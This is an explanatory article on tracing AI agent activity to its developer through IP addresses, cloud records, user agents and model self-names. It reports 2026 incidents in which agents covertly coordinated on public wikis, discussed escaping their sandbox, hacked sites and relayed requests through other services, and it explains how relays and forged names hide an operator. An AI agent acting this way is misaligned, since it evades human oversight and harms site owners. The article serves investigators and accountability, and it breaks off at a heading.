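# Attributing autonomous AI agent activity to a developer: what IP addresses, logs and cloud records can and cannot show

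## What it means to attribute an AI agent's activity

In computer security, attribution is a reasoned judgement about who ran, or is responsible for, activity observed on a network. Investigators have made such judgements about human intruders for decades. In 2026 they increasingly had to make them about AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by using tools such as a browser or a command line.

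DSEWiki is a German-language wiki (a website that visitors can edit) for software developers. It is 25 years old, and people had edited it about 20 times in the past decade, according to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the report that brought the case to light. In late May 2026, pages of links began to appear. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, recounts that a moderator noticed them on 2 June and removed them as spam. The edits resumed on 16 June, with about 13,000 in a week. Nearly all of them came from Microsoft's cloud, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, and about half of the names under the messages hinted at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Business Today (2026) gives "OpenAIResearcher" as an example. A moderator who sees the names Microsoft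 and OpenAI cannot tell from them alone whether either company did anything.

Outsiders with more time have also struggled to identify who runs an agent. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites within about a week of the researchers' report. They could read what the agents had posted, but for most of the newly found sites they could not name the company running the agents. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has its own security staff and records, yet in October it wrote only that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents it described. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) keeps that hedge. The foundation also asked AI companies to run their systems in a way that lets site owners easily identify them (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*).

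### The traces that a website keeps

To load a web page, a program sends a request to a server, the computer that holds the page. The request arrives with an IP address, a number the server uses to send its reply to the right place. Registries assign these numbers to organisations in ranges called address blocks, and anyone can look up a block's holder in a public register.

Cloud hosting complicates the lookup. Cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon rent computers to almost anyone who pays, often by the hour. Requests from a rented machine usually come from an address in the provider's block, so the register lists the provider rather than the customer. In *ChatGPT / openai bot*, a post on a forum for website owners, SumGuy (2024) described a visitor identified as ChatGPT that came from an anonymous Microsoft address, and asked why OpenAI did not use its own addresses. The visit may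 have been genuine, since OpenAI often uses Microsoft's machines, but the address doesn't establish that, because any other Microsoft cloud customer would have had the same sort of address.

The name that SumGuy saw was in the user agent, the line in a web request that identifies the visiting program. The term is unrelated to AI agents, and ordinary browsers send a user agent too. The sender can write anything there. OpenAI publishes the user agent of its crawler GPTBot and a list of the addresses GPTBot uses, so a site owner can check whether a request with that user agent came from a listed address. This helps only with visitors that identify themselves in the user agent. When Willison examined a request from ChatGPT's browsing agent, the user agent was that of Google's Chrome browser, and OpenAI's name appeared in a separate, signed line.

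A server log is the website's record of requests, usually with the address, time, page and user agent of each. An entry might record a request from 203.0.113.7 at 2:04 on 16 June for the page on cashiers' wages, with Chrome on Linux as the user agent. A wiki also keeps a history of edits, with whatever name the editor chose to type. Investigators with legal powers can trace an address further. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* describes the steps for a home computer. A location service places the address in, say, Arkansas, and assignment records identify the internet provider. A subpoena may then get the subscriber's name from the provider, unless it has discarded the record or shares one address among many customers. A volunteer moderator has no subpoena power and can usually trace the address only as far as the provider.

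### Four questions behind "who did it?"

Even a complete trail leaves room for argument, because "who did it?" can mean several things. Lin separates three of them: the machine, the person who pressed the keys or otherwise started the intrusion, and the party ultimately responsible. In Lin's example, an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco comes from a computer in Arkansas whose 84-year-old owner knows nothing about it. A man in Greece controls that computer. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group, and the group's leader is a close friend of a Russian intelligence officer who had recently complained to him about the San Francisco site. What an investigator needs to identify depends on the purpose, since knowing the machine is enough to block the traffic but a prosecutor needs a person to charge.

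AI agents add a question to Lin's three. A human intruder chooses each step, or writes the program that does. The person who starts an agent gives it a task, and the model picks the steps, some of which that person may never have thought of. So there are four things to ask:

- Which machine sent the request?
- Which model chose the action? The company that trained the model is its developer.
- Who operated the agent? The operator is whoever set it running: the developer, a customer, a contractor or someone else.
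- Who is responsible for what the agent did?

People easily confuse the model with the operator, because a product such as ChatGPT carries its developer's name. The internet company Cloudflare keeps a public directory of automated visitors. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* names OpenAI as the company behind that agent but classes its access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. A visit from the agent may therefore start when a member of the public types a request.

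Responsibility differs from the other three questions. Lin notes that it depends heavily on law, policy and politics, and logs cannot settle those. The law may also change. At a US Senate hearing in autumn 2026, both Democrats and Republicans suggested holding AI companies liable for harm that their agents do, Greig reports. The evidence a claimant needs would depend on the meaning of "their agents". If the phrase covers every agent that runs on a company's model, the claimant would need to identify the model but not the operator. The claimant would have to show that the company was the operator if the phrase covers only agents that the company itself set running.

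Different questions about who was behind an agent's activity can have different answers. Suppose a museum finds 4,000 new entries in its public catalogue. The requests came from a server that belongs to a hosting company in Frankfurt. A developer in California made the model that generated the edits and sells access to it by subscription. A data firm in Leeds bought a subscription, wrote the instructions and started the agents. The firm was working for an insurer in Zurich, whose manager had told it in writing to ignore any website's rules on automated visitors. A court that read the letter might well hold the insurer responsible. The agents signed their entries with the developer's name, so the museum can see only that name and the Frankfurt address, although neither the developer nor the hosting company made any decision about the museum.

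If the developer had instead started the agents for its own test, the model and the operator would both trace to California, and responsibility very probably would too, although the machine would still belong to someone else.

### Three explanations that compete

When a developer's name turns up in a log or an edit history, there are three broad ways it could have got there.

- The developer launched the agents itself, for training, testing or its own work. This is an internal run.
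- Someone outside used the developer's models: a paying customer, a contractor, or a thief with a stolen account.
- The developer had no part in it. The agents belonged to a rival, or an impostor borrowed the name, and the activity only appears connected.

All three explanations fit a message that came from Microsoft's cloud under the name "OpenAIResearcher". OpenAI uses that cloud, but so do many other businesses. Some of them are OpenAI's customers and may have told an agent to call itself a researcher or let it pick a name. A prankster could also rent a machine there and type the name. A clue is useful only to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than under the others, and a cloud address and a self-chosen name, taken alone, do little to distinguish these three.

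Who was behind the activity affects what the developer may have to answer for. If the developer ran the agents internally, the activity points to a failure of its own supervision. If a customer was behind it, the questions are what the developer sells, to whom, and how closely it monitors use. If an impostor was behind it, the developer is one of the victims. More than one explanation can apply to the same case. For example, a copycat can add a few messages to those left by someone else's agents, which became easier once the agents' names and habits were public.

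The researchers concluded that the DSEWiki activity came from an internal run, and OpenAI has since acknowledged the incident. Because the answer is known, the case can be used to test attribution methods.

### Levels of attribution

The researchers reached their view before OpenAI acknowledged anything, so they had to judge what they could conclude and how confidently. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) addresses this problem in the context of espionage and military operations. It argues that attribution is a matter of degree, though people often treat it as a puzzle that is either solved or unsolved, and that investigators reduce their uncertainty on three levels.

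At the tactical level, analysts establish how the incident happened, including the addresses, code and sequence of actions involved. At the operational level, they combine these technical findings with other information to form competing hypotheses about the nature of the operation and the kind of actor behind it. At the strategic level, they ask who is responsible, why they did it, and what response would be fitting. Rid and Buchanan also count communicating the result as part of attribution, because the public and most officials will see only a small fraction of the evidence.

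Uncertainty tends to grow from the tactical level to the operational and strategic levels, because records often give a definite answer to a technical question, while a motive has to be inferred. On DSEWiki, the tactical finding was that the edits came from Microsoft's cloud. The operational finding, which took a good deal of reading, was that the editors were agents helping each other through a timed quiz. The strategic questions were whose agents they were and whether anybody had wanted them to behave like this, and these were the hardest to answer from outside.

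Rid and Buchanan use "aperture", a term from intelligence officers, to mean the range of sources that investigators can bring to a case. Their example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into the US Defense Department, NASA and other bodies that came to light in 1998. Investigators needed more than the traces on the computers to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. They also used signals intelligence, human sources and old overhead photographs of suspect buildings. Rid and Buchanan conclude from this that states with capable intelligence agencies are better placed than private firms to attribute intrusions.

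An AI agent's developer may be better placed than outside investigators to attribute its activity. The researchers at collusion.wiki point out that they could see only what the agents wrote on the wiki, while the agents' "chain of thought", the text a model produces before it acts, stayed inside OpenAI. In an internal run, the developer can see more of the evidence than anyone else, but it is also the suspect.

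### What changes when the actor is an agent

Many older attribution methods rely on intruders being human. Rid and Buchanan give several examples. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five members of the Chinese army, and noted in the indictment that the intruders switched off their control systems over lunch, at night and at weekends, which matched office hours in Shanghai. Analysts at the security company Kaspersky read the slang inside a piece of spying software, Careto, as a sign of native Spanish speakers. A leader of the hacking group Anonymous once forgot to log in to Tor, a network that hides a user's IP address, and so exposed his own. A researcher at another security company, CrowdStrike, traced the nickname "cpyy" to a real name in registration data, then to a photo album, and finally to an army building in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan warn that working hours and language are easy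 to fake, but investigators widely use both to support a case.

An AI agent has no nationality or working day. It writes in whatever language the task calls for, and any rhythm in its activity may come from whoever starts and stops the runs. It also has no personal past, so it can't let slip an old email account or family photo. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that agents posted on DSEWiki under 3,700 different names. There may be no person to trace behind any of those names, and they may belong to fewer than 3,700 agents, since one agent can easily create several.

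Signs of effort are also harder to interpret when the activity comes from an AI agent. In Rid and Buchanan's scheme, the resources an attacker uses can indicate how highly the attacker values the target, and repeated attacks on one target by the same method can indicate a large organisation with confused orders. Both inferences assume that attackers have to ration their effort. Rowan H-J (2026), in *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields*, counted more than 16,500 automated scans of a United Nations trade statistics service in just over two months. From human intruders, that many scans would suggest a strong interest in the plastics trade. Rowan H-J thinks the agents were probably trying to answer questions about trade figures.

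The example also bears on motive. Lin observes that attribution usually becomes a concern once investigators have concluded that the harm was intentional. An agent can do something that looks like deliberate intrusion when its operator only wanted the answer to a quiz question. Investigators then need to explain both why the operator set the task and why the model carried it out that way.

Repetition can help investigators link agents' activity. Unlike a person, a model can be run as thousands of near-identical copies on similar tasks, and the copies tend to reuse phrases and invent names on the same odd pattern. Axios reports that within hours of the DSEWiki report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, was sharing further sites after giving the published data to his own agent and telling it to look for such patterns. Investigators call a large group of linked agents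 a swarm, whether or not anyone meant the agents to work together.

Such repetition is good evidence that two sets of traces belong together. It is weaker evidence of who the operator was, because two customers of one developer can run the same model and see much the same behavior. Even a firm link between a swarm and a developer applies only to that swarm. The collusion.wiki researchers think the agents on DSEWiki were probably a different swarm from the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a few weeks later.

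Four incidents of 2026 supply most of the material for testing these methods. In order of their first well-supported dates, they are:

- **From 6 March:** agents send web traffic through urlquery.net, a web security service, as Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, report; possible traces go back to November 2025.
- **5 May to 18 June:** the hack of RubyGems, a public store of code for the Ruby programming language, by the dates that Cable and colleagues give.
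- **24 May to 2 July:** agents post about 18,000 messages on the German wiki and related sites; the researchers publish on 4 September.
- **9 to 13 July:** about 700 OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face; METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, publishes its investigation on 26 August.

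## What an IP address can and cannot show

Suppose a wiki's log contains the sample entry given earlier, a request from 203.0.113.7 at 2:04 on 16 June for the page on cashiers' wages. An agent made the request from a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which a model can run programs. The moderator wants to trace the address back to the sandbox, and then to whoever started the agent. Several machines may stand between the sandbox and the wiki, and any of them may replace the request's address with its own.

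### From the sandbox to the log

The sandbox runs on a rented machine in a cloud provider's data centre. *Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale* (Pauley, Domico and colleagues, 2025) describes how the large providers connect such machines. The provider gives each machine a private address, say 10.0.4.17. Private addresses work only inside one network, and many networks use the same ones, so 10.0.4.17 would not identify the machine to an outsider. When the machine sends a request to the internet, a gateway replaces the private address with a public one, here 203.0.113.7, in a process called network address translation. The gateway keeps a temporary table of these replacements so that it can send each reply back to the right machine.

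The number of IP addresses in a log is a poor guide to the number of agents. A machine needs its own public address only if outsiders must be able to start a connection to it. An agent that looks things up on the web makes outgoing requests, so its machine can share a gateway's public address with others, and a thousand agents can appear in a log under one address. A busy gateway may also use several public addresses and send one agent's requests through different ones, which makes one agent look like several.

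| Stage of the request | Sender's address at that stage | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the sandbox's network | 10.0.4.17 (private) | The operator and the cloud provider |
| After the gateway | 203.0.113.7 (public) | The website, if the request goes there directly |
| After a relay, if there is one | 198.51.100.20 (the relay's) | The website |

A relay is a service that passes on a request. Many websites use a similar service at their own end, called a content delivery network, a company that receives requests for other people's sites and answers them from its own servers. Unless the site's owner has set up the site's log to keep the visitor's address, the log will contain the delivery network's address, and a search for the sender will lead back to the site's own supplier.

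The IP address in a server's log is almost always the real address of the last machine in the chain. A sender can put anything in the user agent, but the reply goes to the IP address, so a sender who fakes it won't receive the reply. The two machines also have to exchange messages before the server will accept a request. Pauley and colleagues add that address translation stops cloud customers from faking the source address of their traffic.

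### Looking up the holder

The moderator can look up 203.0.113.7 in a public register. Five regional registries keep these records, and people usually search them with a tool called WHOIS. An entry gives the range that contains the address, the organisation that holds the range and, normally, a contact for reporting abuse.

The holder of a block of addresses can assign parts of it to other organisations and register those parts too, so one address may fall under several nested entries. *The Multifractal IP Address Structure* (2025) reports that entries for end users cluster in particular parts of the parent block. Outside Africa, 25% to 37% of these entries showed signs of two or more levels of grouping between the entry and its registered parent. An investigator should look for the narrowest entry, because a broader one may name a telecoms company when the narrowest names the hospital that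 uses the addresses.

In a public cloud, the registration entries for an IP address usually identify only the provider. Services that estimate an address's location can at best locate the data centre, and the operator may be on another continent.

### Shared and reassigned addresses

Even a correct lookup identifies only the holder of the address block, who may have many users on a single address. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address* distinguishes addresses that several users share at the same time from those that a provider gives to one user after another.

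Simultaneous sharing is very common. Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, measured it using a large content delivery network's hourly request counts for each address over three weekdays in July 2025. One household's traffic is irregular, but when many households use the same address, their habits average out and the total rises and falls smoothly over the day. The researchers used Fourier analysis to break each address's hourly counts into regular waves, then rebuilt the curve from the three strongest. They classed an address as "massively shared" if its strongest wave had a period of 24 hours and the rebuilt curve accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the real one.

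To estimate how many people that implies, they combined the traffic of subscribers who each had a separate address. For one American internet provider, the combined traffic consistently passed the test at about 75 subscribers. In other networks, the number ranged from 45 to 160.

By this measure, only 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses (the older, scarcer type) were massively shared, but they sent 41.1% of IPv4 requests. The method is more likely to miss a shared address than to include an unshared one by mistake, so the true share is probably higher. The share of requests also grew from 36% in January 2024 to 45% in October 2025. Most of the shared traffic came from ordinary internet providers. Another 12% or 14% came from cloud providers (Hsu and colleagues give both figures), much of it through gateways that carry all of a company's staff browsing and through services that hide their users'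 addresses.

Hsu and colleagues found that an AI search engine that fetches pages when people ask it questions produced the same smooth daily curve as human browsing. Traffic from ordinary search engines' crawlers was either constant or came in bursts. A daily curve is therefore some evidence that the requests come from customers rather than an internal run. It would be a weak clue on a small site, however. Hsu and colleagues could see traffic to a whole delivery network, while a wiki may get too few requests from an address to show any curve. An internal run could also follow the working day if staff start it each morning.

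Different customers of one cloud can also share an address. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-tenant Public Clouds* (2015) found that, on platforms where customers supply a program and the provider manages the machine, programs on the same machine often have the same public address. The researchers used this to detect which programs shared a machine on Heroku, one such platform. On these platforms, an address and an exact time may still match several customers.

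Reassignment can mislead an investigator who compares an address with records from another day. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (2022), researchers rented more than 3 million servers in one region of Amazon's cloud over 101 days, beginning in March 2021. They received 1.5 million different addresses, 56% of the available pool.

The addresses still received traffic meant for their earlier holders. The project received more than 5 million messages from other cloud services, many with sensitive contents such as financial transactions. Domain names can also keep pointing to an address after their owners have given it up. The project identified 5,446 vulnerable domains, 23 of them among the thousand most popular. If a subdomain of an AI company points to a suspicious address, the setting may therefore be left over from when the company held that address, and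 a stranger may be using it now.

*Be careful where you point to* (2019), published by APNIC, the registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes a smaller test of how quickly a particular address can move between accounts. Researchers gave up a cloud address under one account and tried to get it back under another. They requested two addresses a second and got it back in just under 28 minutes, after roughly 3,350 attempts.

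Pauley and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that Amazon picks addresses more or less at random but waits 30 minutes before reusing one. Microsoft's and Google's clouds also appear to choose at random. If each customer kept an address for ten minutes, with a 30-minute gap between customers, 36 customers could hold the same address in a day.

These experiments measure how fast addresses can change hands when someone is trying to collect them. Ordinary customers may keep an address far longer. They can also reserve one and keep it until they release it, as Pauley and McDaniel explain in *Cloud Squatting*. The register looks the same in both cases, so an outsider can't tell a reserved address from one that will belong to someone else within hours.

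The same uncertainty affects databases that label addresses as malicious or as belonging to a certain company. *Cloud Watching* (2023) points out that cloud services occupy addresses whose previous users had varied reputations, so a label from March may describe a customer who left in April. Pauley and colleagues discuss a remedy called tagging, in which the provider prefers to give customers addresses they previously released. Tagging was designed for security, but it would also make old address records better evidence.

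### Registered blocks, published ranges and rented addresses

People often call an IP address "an OpenAI address" without saying whether OpenAI is the registered holder of the address block, has published the range for one of its products, or merely rents machines in the cloud that the address belongs to. These are very different grounds for attributing activity to OpenAI.

An address block registered to the developer gives the closest link. It supports the conclusion that the request came from a network the developer controls. The machine may still be in someone else's data centre, because Pauley and McDaniel note that organisations can bring their own addresses into a cloud.

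Employees browse the web from company networks, and after an incident they may well visit the affected site. On DSEWiki, collusion.wiki dates the first visit from "OpenAI-related" addresses to 21 June, four weeks after the agents' first successful edit. Thirty-three such addresses visited on 26 June, after the agents had stopped editing, apart from a brief return in July. The researchers attribute these visits to individuals at OpenAI. Nearly all the edits had come from Microsoft's cloud, so someone who searched the log only for addresses closely linked to OpenAI would probably have found the people reading about the incident and missed the agents that caused it.

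With published ranges, the developer itself supplies the link. OpenAI gives a separate address list for each of four automated visitors:

- GPTBot collects pages that may go into training.
- OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search results.
- OAI-AdsBot checks pages that advertisers submit.
- ChatGPT-User may visit a page when someone asks ChatGPT, or a customised version of it, a question.

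OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* adds lists for ChatGPT's plugins and other integrations, and for Codex cloud, which connects to services such as the code-hosting site GitHub. A match with any of these lists makes an impostor unlikely, since someone faking the address would not receive the replies. It also points to a product, which often suggests who started the request. OpenAI runs GPTBot's crawls itself. It says that users initiate ChatGPT-User's visits, and that a site's robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what to avoid, may therefore not apply to them.

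According to the documentation, a match identifies "an OpenAI-operated network, not a specific user or workspace". Two companies that use Codex cloud could reach the same server from the same range, and the server's owner could not tell them apart by address. OpenAI also does not describe any of these lists as covering agents that it runs for training or testing, so an internal run might come from addresses on none of them.

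An address in a general cloud range is much weaker evidence. Reuters reported that investigators had traced some of the agent activity on other websites to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI "sometimes uses". As on DSEWiki, requests from such an address could have come from OpenAI or from another Azure customer. The address does show that the request passed through a machine in that cloud, so an investigator knows which provider to ask.

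An address in another cloud would not do much to clear OpenAI, either. A developer can rent from several providers, and agents can send requests through machines that their operator never rented. According to collusion.wiki, the agents on DSEWiki also used addresses from Amazon's cloud and DigitalOcean, a smaller provider.

### When the developer's list is incomplete

A developer's published list of IP addresses may be incomplete, so a visitor from an unlisted address could still be the developer's. Complaints on OpenAI's developer forum illustrate this problem.

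Genuine ChatGPT traffic has evidently come from addresses that OpenAI's own published list left out. In summer 2026 msandersfresha (2026), in *[bug] unpublished IP addresses*, reported connections to a chat application from seven addresses that OpenAI's list for ChatGPT integrations, last updated on 24 June, did not cover. A later message in the thread listed eleven ranges, 192 addresses in all, that had sent requests with OpenAI's usual user agent for such connections. Anyone can copy a user agent, so this did not prove the traffic was genuine, and the poster asked OpenAI to confirm it. The reply was that OpenAI had refreshed the list on 8 July and that it now covered every range in the thread.

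In another reply, someone who apparently works at OpenAI called "our IP ranges" "best effort" and said they would remain so for now. The person strongly recommended verifying the visitor's identity cryptographically instead.

*Whitelisted OpenAI IPs from chatgpt_connectors.json but seeing calls from other IPs*, a thread on the same forum, describes a similar case. A developer opened an app inside ChatGPT and saw requests from unlisted addresses that seemed to be Microsoft's. Someone replied that this was expected, because some requests travel through Microsoft's infrastructure, but suggested asking OpenAI to confirm it. The explanation is therefore weaker evidence than the corrected list of 8 July. The same person also suggested accepting all of Azure's ranges, perhaps with another means of verification. Without one, that would let in requests from every other Azure customer.

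OpenAI warns that its IP ranges can change, and each file listing them includes its creation time. An investigator with a log from 1 July needs the list as it stood on 1 July, because today's list may include addresses OpenAI acquired after the incident or omit ones it has since given up. Even the 1 July list would have omitted some of the addresses in the forum thread.

### Relays

When a request goes through a relay, the website logs the relay's address instead of the sender's. Tor, a relay network designed to protect privacy, passes traffic through a series of volunteers' computers, and the website logs only the last computer's address. A tunnel carries traffic inside a connection to another computer, which sends it on from its own address.

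Other services act as relays while doing a different job. A link scanner such as urlquery.net, which agents used in the spring of 2026, opens a link to check whether it is dangerous. A web archive opens a page to save a copy, and a page-to-text service opens one to return only its text. In each case, the website's log contains the service's IP address but not that of whoever asked for the page.

The Wikimedia Foundation's account of agents on its sites shows how an IP address could mislead an investigator. Greig reports that the foundation found edits that seemed designed to use a citation tool as a relay to retrieve material from other sites. Agents also tried and failed to fetch other websites through Etherpad, a note-taking tool the foundation hosts. If such a request had succeeded, the other website would have logged a Wikimedia address. The site's owner could have looked up the address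 correctly but wrongly concluded that the foundation was scraping the site.

ChatGPT can also act as a relay. If someone in Lisbon asks it to open a page, the site may log one of OpenAI's published addresses, even though that person requested the visit. Relays can therefore make a developer's agents look unconnected to the developer, and can put the developer's address on a visit that an outsider requested.

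Some relays are easy to recognise because their operators publish the addresses their traffic comes from. The Tor project does this, and so do some commercial services. Hsu and colleagues found that, for the cloud company with the most shared traffic over IPv6 (the newer address type), all of that traffic came from one anonymisation service that publicly lists its addresses. A private tunnel through a rented server is on no such list, and in a log it looks like any other cloud machine.

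To trace a request past a relay, an investigator needs the relay's records. If the relay kept them, they may contain the address it received the request from, but that address may belong to another relay. Some relays add a line containing the sender's address to the request. A sender can also write such a line, so it is good evidence only if the investigator knows that the relay added it.

### What only the cloud provider can resolve

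Suppose 203.0.113.7 is a cloud address and no relay was involved. The moderator still needs to know which customer had it at 2:04 on 16 June. No public register records this, but the cloud provider should be able to find out because it assigned the address. Pauley and colleagues say that providers use address translation partly because it gives them a central view of address allocations. In their model, each allocation has a customer, a start and an end, and no two customers hold the same address at once.

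With such records, the provider can simply look up which allocation of 203.0.113.7 was active at 2:04 and find the subscription, Microsoft's term for the account unit under which a customer rents machines. A time-zone error of one hour could lead the provider to the previous customer instead. If several customers shared the address through a gateway, the provider will also need the source port, a number that distinguishes connections, which many website logs omit.

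Anyone can send the provider an abuse report with the address and the time. The provider may then warn the customer or shut down the machine, but it will not normally identify the customer to the person who complained. An investigator usually needs legal authority to find out. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets government investigators use a subpoena to obtain basic subscriber details, including the customer's name, means of payment and temporarily assigned network addresses. They can also require the provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request, while they seek a subpoena or court order. A private claimant can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for permission to subpoena the provider. Investigators in another country may have to go through their own courts or a treaty, and the provider may delete records in the meantime if nobody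 has asked it to keep them.

The name on the subscription may still not be the operator's. Pauley and colleagues mention that attackers steal cloud credentials and that someone can open several accounts with private payment cards. A reseller may also have rented the machine for a client.

If the subscription belongs to an AI developer, an impostor is much less likely, but the developer may use its rented machines both for its own tests and for agents its customers start. For example, Microsoft could establish that OpenAI had rented the machine behind 203.0.113.7, but an investigator would need OpenAI's records to find out whether an OpenAI researcher or a paying customer started the agent on it.

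## Names, labels and signatures that agents give

A moderator who can't get the cloud provider's records can still examine what the visitor supplied, which may include a user agent string, a name, a recognisable writing style or signed requests. These clues differ in how hard they are to fake and in what they identify when genuine.

| Clue | What it takes to fake | What it identifies if genuine |
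|---|---|---|
| User agent | Copying a line of text | A crawler, browser or other program |
| Name in a message or form | Typing it, or telling an agent to use it | Usually the model or its developer |
| Style and behaviour | Running the same model, or imitating it | The model, or the software that runs it |
| Cryptographic signature | Getting hold of a private key | The holder of the key |

### User agents

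In August 2026 the security company GreyNoise, which monitors internet traffic through its own sensors, described a large case of forged user agents, in which a group of automated scanners posed as 13 AI crawlers from eight companies. According to *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to Target Credentials*, the scanners requested cloud access keys, password stores and `.env` files, which store applications' secrets, from websites.

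Requests under six crawler names belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity came from the same 824 IP addresses. *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials* (Markovic, 2026) dates this traffic to between 28 July and 23 August and reproduces a GreyNoise chart in which the six volumes are within 0.2% of each other. The requests probably came from a program rotating through a list of names, since four competing companies would hardly send equal numbers of requests from the same machines.

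GreyNoise could also group the requests by software fingerprint, a short code computed from technical details of each request. The requests under all six names had the same fingerprint. PPC Land's *Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses* (2026) adds that this fingerprint had appeared with more than 1,500 user agents over 90 days, mostly those of ordinary browsers.

The user agents alone did not show that they were forged. The one the scanners sent for ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, matched the real one character for character. So GreyNoise checked every address that had sent a forged name against the lists of crawler addresses that the four companies and Amazon publish, and found no matches. In the same weeks, thousands of sessions under the name ClaudeBot did come from Anthropic's published range, so Anthropic's list was evidently not out of date.

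The 824 unlisted addresses were stronger evidence of forgery than a single one would have been, because published lists can be incomplete. The visitors' behaviour also suggested forgery. The real ClaudeBot requested robots.txt more often than any other file (12% of its requests) and never requested a file of credentials. The scanners never requested robots.txt under any of the six names. Its absence from a single visit would mean little, because real crawlers keep a copy of the file and don't fetch it every time.

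The scanners used "Google-Extended" as a user agent in 263,849 sessions. This name can be recognized as false without checking IP addresses, because Google has no crawler called that. Site owners write "Google-Extended" in robots.txt to keep their pages out of AI training. The scanners also used two Amazon crawler names, in even greater volume, with user agents that differ from the ones Amazon documents.

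The check gave good reason to rule out the named companies' crawlers, but it did not identify who ran the scanners, and GreyNoise does not attribute the activity to anyone. The addresses were in 795 separate networks, so they did not suggest a single source either.

Such forgery is common, and it often works. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* counts more than 6 million requests in which the sender posed as an AI crawler while looking for private files. PPC Land cites a test in which the security company DataDome visited 698,214 websites with the forged user agent of an AI assistant. Almost 80% of the sites neither blocked nor challenged the visit.

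A company can also leave its name out of the user agent. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of making 3 to 6 million requests a day under an ordinary browser's user agent, in addition to 20 to 25 million under the names of Perplexity's own crawlers. A user agent that names a developer or an ordinary browser is therefore poor evidence of whether the developer sent the request.

### Names that models give themselves

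When an agent fills in a form or signs a message, it may name its model or developer, and the name may be wrong. The model gives a name that its training or instructions made likely, because it has no way to look up where it came from. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, explain that a model whose developer has not trained it to give the right name may fall back on patterns in its general training text. Much of the writing about AI assistants is about ChatGPT, so a model from another company can call itself ChatGPT.

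A model can also pick up a name through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Users have since reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 introduces itself as Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* cites a test in which K3 was given the start of its own answer and completed it with exact version codes, such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", that real Claude models never give for themselves. Even a precise version code therefore does not prove that Claude wrote a message.

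Li and colleagues tested 27 models in 2024 and found this kind of confusion in seven (26%). The confused models' outputs differed clearly from those of the models they named, and Li and colleagues concluded that the cause was hallucination (a model's tendency to produce plausible falsehoods) rather than copying. The difference is good evidence that the seven were not other companies' models under new labels, but weaker evidence against distillation, because a model can learn from another's answers and still write differently overall.

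How often models give a wrong name depends heavily on the prompt. In *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey of 102 models, 36 named a different model at least once. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT in answer to one prompt and DeepSeek in answer to another. *Who do LLMs self identify as* extended the survey to 190 models and found that about 60% gave something other than their official name at least once, but the median model did so in under 1% of its answers.

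Models misidentify themselves more often when the questions are harder. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 models, with 90 or 120 conversations each, by hiding questions about identity in stories, puzzles and pictures and following up when a model avoided answering. Depending on the model, 0% to 82% of conversations included a direct claim to a wrong identity, with MiniMax-M2.5 the highest. The rate fell from 61% in Kimi K2.5 to 11% in K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between an older and a newer version of Alibaba's Qwen.

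The figures most relevant to attribution come from *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), which had agents built on 15 models attack decoy servers. Three of the decoys asked each agent which model it was running on before fulfilling its request. Agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, and only false names in 7%. The decoys rejected well-known false names and asked again, which an ordinary website wouldn't do. The first name an agent gave was correct in 76% of runs.

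Most of the false names were placeholders, bare company names or models no longer on sale. Twelve of the 15 models at some point falsely gave their name as GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and 13 as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though only one of the 15 was OpenAI's. In one run, xAI's Grok 4.6 sent 123 declarations under 69 different strings. The first and last declarations gave the name GPT-4o, and only one gave the model's true name. OpenAI's and Anthropic's names are evidently among those that other companies' models most often falsely give. A message naming OpenAI is therefore weaker evidence for OpenAI than a message naming an obscure developer would be for that developer.

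An operator can also choose the name an agent gives. When Pasquini and colleagues instructed agents to give a particular false name, the agents did so in 92% of runs. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that a short instruction such as "You are model XX" generally overrode the name a model had learned in training, although some models occasionally contradicted the instruction.

A person can also type a company's name without using a model. All of these doubts apply to the names on the German wiki.

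A genuine name may belong to the tool rather than the model. GreyNoise describes attackers who ran hundreds of agents using Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, with a DeepSeek model. The attackers broke into at least 440 installations of the printing software PaperCut. If an investigator had found "Codex" in a log and blamed OpenAI's models, they would have misidentified both the model and the operator.

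### Style and behaviour

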